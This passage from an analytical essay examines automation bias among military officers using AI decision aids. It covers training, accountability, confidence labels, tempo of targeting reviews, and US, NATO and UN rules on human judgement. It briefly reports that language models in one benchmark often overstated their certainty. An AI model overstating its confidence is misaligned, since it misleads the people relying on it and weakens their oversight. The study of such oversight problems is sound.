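Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who saw false diagnoses during training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch more closely for faults the aid had missed. Officers using a language model may therefore need to see each of its typical failures during training, such as an omitted option, a false fact and a wrong travel time. In the 2008 experiment, training with the aid took three 20-minute units, but the full course and test filled two four-hour sessions.

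Telling people about typical errors takes only minutes and can make them less likely to follow an automated aid's wrong instructions. In Skitka's experiment with students working alone or in pairs, one group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Simply ordering students to verify every instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one on the screen. None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed.

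Drivers also ignore prompts. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". These results are compatible with that claim if "prevented" means eliminated, because even Skitka's best group followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. But an hour of training can still be worthwhile if it removes a third of such errors.

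Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* reports on a study that compared cadets with civilians and did not train anyone, so the evidence from soldiers is much more limited than the headline suggests. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, said more cautiously that training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military.

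Training can also make officers trust a program too little. The spacecraft students saw the aid miss a fifth of the faults during practice. An officer who expects that failure rate from a program that errs once in 100 cases may waste time on checks or reject good advice, so a course should also tell officers how often the program is right.

### Holding people accountable

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for their mistakes. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

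Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights. In a reanalysis of the data, the pilots' own sense of accountability seemed to matter more. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. Imposing accountability may also have added little because pilots already answer for the lives on board. Officers also answer for lives, so telling a battalion commander that he is accountable is unlikely to change much.

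Rosen and Anderson-Samways want armed forces to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Naming someone takes almost no time and would make it easier to investigate a bad strike, but it won't improve the decision if that person lacks the time or evidence to check the target. If superiors make a unit explain every target it failed to strike, but seldom one it wrongly approved, accountability gives its officers a reason to approve more.

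### Answering before the machine does

An officer can write down an answer before seeing the software's. Researchers often use this design to count how often people switch to the AI's answer, a measure that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "switch fraction". The aircraft identification studies with civilians and cadets used it too, but everyone who received advice had already answered, so the studies do not establish whether answering first reduces over-reliance.

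Some arithmetic suggests that it could help. Suppose an officer alone identifies 75 vehicles out of 100 correctly as hostile or friendly, an aid identifies 90, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 70 vehicles and be right about 67.5 of them, or 96 per cent. They will disagree on the other 30, and the aid will be right about 22.5 of those. The officer should therefore accept the answers they agree on and spend his time on the 30 disputed vehicles. If he settles a share *x* of the disputes correctly, he gets

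67.5 + 30*x*

vehicles right. This beats the aid's 90 only if *x* is above 75 per cent. By simply trusting himself in every dispute, he would get 75 right, and by looking again and settling nine disputes in ten correctly, he would get 94.5.

This method also takes less time than checking every vehicle thoroughly. If a first answer takes one minute and a thorough check takes five, the officer needs 250 minutes for 100 first answers and 30 checks. Checking all 100 vehicles thoroughly would take 500 minutes.

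The benefit of having officers enter their own answer before seeing the software's depends on the two making different mistakes. If both rely on the same outdated database, they will agree on its errors and the officer will not recheck them. A hurried officer might also type any answer to get to the software's. But the written answers would still leave a record, which a headquarters could use to learn how often its officers were right to overrule the software.

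### Explanations, confidence and plain analysis

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the main approaches to reducing over-reliance into two groups. Some get people to consider the evidence for themselves, while others use explanations or statements of the system's certainty to help people understand how reliable it is.

Explanations can help people spot bad advice, but they can also make it more persuasive. According to research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, a program that reports tanks at a bridge could link to the satellite image it used, which an analyst could check in seconds. If the program instead wrote a paragraph about why the enemy would want tanks there, the analyst would have to read more without getting any evidence to check.

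In a recent online experiment, 200 people estimated prices with advice from an AI. Explanations directly helped them reject false recommendations, but also made them trust the AI's competence more and shifted responsibility towards it. The researchers argue that these last two effects can make decisions worse overall.

Statements of confidence are quicker to use. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations and labels 80 as 95 per cent certain and 20 as 60 per cent certain. If the labels are accurate, four of the first group and eight of the second are wrong. An officer who checks only the 20 doubtful ones can find eight of the twelve errors with a fifth of the work. If the labels are inaccurate, the officer checks the wrong recommendations, and the language models in *MA-Bench* often overstated their certainty.

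A program could also give no recommendation when it is unsure. In an experiment with a simulated process control task, people's accuracy fell much further when a previously perfect aid gave wrong advice than when it stopped working. People easily notice a missing recommendation and then have to think for themselves. This is a reason to prefer an aid that sometimes gives no advice, as long as its users can still do the task without it.

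Designers can go further and supply analysis without a recommendation. The pooled experiments on degrees of automation generally support this, because losses were most likely when automation selected the action. But an analysis can determine a decision almost as much as a recommendation can. Once the spacecraft students believed the false diagnosis, the choice of repair followed from it. A map that puts the enemy's reserves in the north strongly favors an attack in the south. To leave the decision open, the software would have to show other places where the reserves might be. The staff would then have to compare the possibilities and choose a plan, which takes time that a missile crew does not have.

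### What a crew, a staff and a government can do

No trial has tested which safeguards suit which level of command. The matches below are inferences from the time and people available at each level.

A crew with seconds to act has to rely mostly on work done earlier, and its best safeguard may be a decision made beforehand at a higher level. On US Navy ships with the AEGIS system, crews can set rules in advance for how it identifies contacts, based on factors such as location, speed and course. They can also allow it to fire automatically at threats that meet set conditions, and a person can halt the engagement. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use decision support systems, and prepare to change the settings as conditions change.

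Tailored settings can help a lot when real threats are rare. In the earlier Patriot example, the system raised 9 true alarms and 41 false ones. If narrower criteria removed nine-tenths of the false alarms and none of the true ones, the share of alarms that were real would rise from 18 per cent to about 69 per cent, and the crew would need no extra time. However, an unusual enemy missile might not meet the narrower criteria.

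Designers also have to decide whether the crew can override a limit. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Airbus aircraft, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding certain limits, with Boeing aircraft, whose computers warn pilots but let them continue. Both companies have good safety records, and both have had disasters. An absolute limit works even when the crew is too busy to notice a warning, while a warning lets the crew respond to a situation the designers did not expect. For example, an absolute ban on automatic fire into a civilian air corridor could protect airliners from a software error, though not from a crew that fires by mistake. An enemy who learned of the ban could attack along the corridor.

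Rehearsal has to include cases where the usual response is wrong. Critics of the Army's Patriot training said it stressed "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. The Navy taught more scepticism, but that did not remove the danger. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that their equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, but also told them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct reply.

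A planning staff has enough time to draft one option without the machine. Two planners could do this while their colleagues work with the software, and the staff could then compare the results. The two would work from the original reports, because reviewers who share a system also share its errors. In the earlier example, a corps had 4 to 5.5 hours to develop courses of action, so it could easily spare two people for an hour. A battalion with 72 to 96 minutes might have time for only a sketch map and a few sentences.

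Drafting an unaided option also keeps the staff in practice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that officers who repeatedly defer to AI will lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. Investigators and analysts raised a similar concern about airline pilots after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After the autopilot shut off, the crew stalled the aircraft, and many warnings in quick succession made it hard for them to recognise what was happening.

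Before deciding to go to war, a national government can have a second team analyze the raw intelligence without seeing the first team's conclusions or using its software. If the two teams reached different conclusions, they could tell the president which facts would resolve the disagreement. The second analysis might take days or weeks, but that is a short delay when the alternative may be a mistaken war. It would help less if both teams depended on the same informant, or if the president had already decided.

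A nuclear warning leaves no time for a rival analysis, so a government needs to do that work in peacetime. For instance, it could decide what evidence it would want besides an alarm from a single system. In this case a president needs much the same safeguards as a missile crew, which suggests that the time available matters more than the level of command.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An article in *War on the Rocks* points out that the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require continuous human oversight, which even many conventional weapons lack once fired.

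Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the directive covers weapons but not the software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Kahn reads the phrase about human judgment more broadly, as an approach to every military use of AI. Both can be right, because a principle can guide a whole department even if the binding rule covers only weapons. But the principle alone gives little practical help to an officer using a planning aid.

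According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and there has been no public sign of a new version since. CSIS wants the new rule to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike them as a weapon system in its own right. This would close much of the gap for targeting, though perhaps not for campaign planning.

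Congress has considered its own rules. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which would write requirements for human judgement into law, again for autonomous weapons. By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Neither the bill's introduction nor the panel's approval is enough to make these rules law.

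The Pentagon's six tenets for AI in general, from a 2021 memo, stress oversight, verification and monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The report examined ten AI projects, most of which had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and those on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The ten projects are a small share of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

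Allied and international texts use similar language. An article on The Cove quotes the British and NATO wording, and *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the phrase that a UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses. Kahn notes that the group's draft text and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a non-binding agreement between states, both refer to automation bias. The declaration asks states to reduce that risk by training the people who use or approve military AI.

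| Text | What it asks of people | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| UK Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | "Appropriate human oversight" | Defence AI |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Defence AI |
| UN expert group's current wording | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Lethal autonomous weapons |
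| Political Declaration | Training against automation bias | Military AI |

None of this wording sets different duties for different levels of command. The American directive names commanders and operators, but both roles exist at many levels, and the directive applies equally to every part of the Defense Department. Words such as "appropriate" and "context" allow an army to demand more checking from a theatre headquarters than from a gun crew, but they do not specify how much. This flexibility is sensible, since a fixed rule such as "ten minutes per decision" would be fatal for the crew and far too lax for a cabinet. It also lets an army call almost any amount of checking appropriate.

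Hepworth and colleagues come closest to linking human responsibility to the work of command. They think "control" suggests that a person supervises each of a machine's actions, and they prefer "meaningful human command", in which commanders state their intent and set limits on risk, as they do for human subordinates. Their proposal concerns robots and autonomous systems more than planning aids. It would also depend heavily on the orders that commanders write before an operation, so a poor order could do harm before anyone could check the result.

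### When the check becomes a formality

At a high enough tempo, a human check may become a formality. In some of the Patriot mistakes in 2003, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm each engagement, and the person confirmed an incorrect identification. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a researcher who says that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system". Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at every stage, but acknowledge that the recommendations are hard to verify under time pressure.

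The reply is that commanders often choose the tempo. The Army preferred to run Patriot in automatic mode because it was faster, while the Navy gave people a larger part in using a very similar system. In an attack, commanders also decide how many targets to strike and how many people will review them. If a headquarters has *R* reviewers who each work *H* hours a day and spend *m* minutes on a target, it can review

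60*RH*/*m*

targets a day. Ten reviewers who work eight hours and spend ten minutes on each target can review 480. If they have to review every target at three separate stages, they can clear only 160. A commander who wants to strike 1,000 targets after a single ten-minute review can find 21 reviewers, or take just over two days. If he insists on one day with ten reviewers, he has cut each review to under five minutes, whatever the written procedure requires.

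This reply works best for planned strikes on fixed targets. It works badly when the enemy sets the pace, as when a ship's captain must respond to an incoming missile before it hits. Many cases fall in between. A mobile rocket launcher may move within the hour, and a commander who takes longer to check it could lose soldiers to its next salvo. He can still take that time, but he must weigh the danger of delay against the risk of a wrong strike.

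Armies can also measure whether a check has become a formality. In an exercise, a headquarters could plant 20 wrong targets in its reviewers' list and count how many wrong and good targets they reject at different speeds. If they catch 15 of the 20 at ten minutes per target but only four at two minutes, the commander can estimate how many more wrong targets reviewers will miss at the faster pace.
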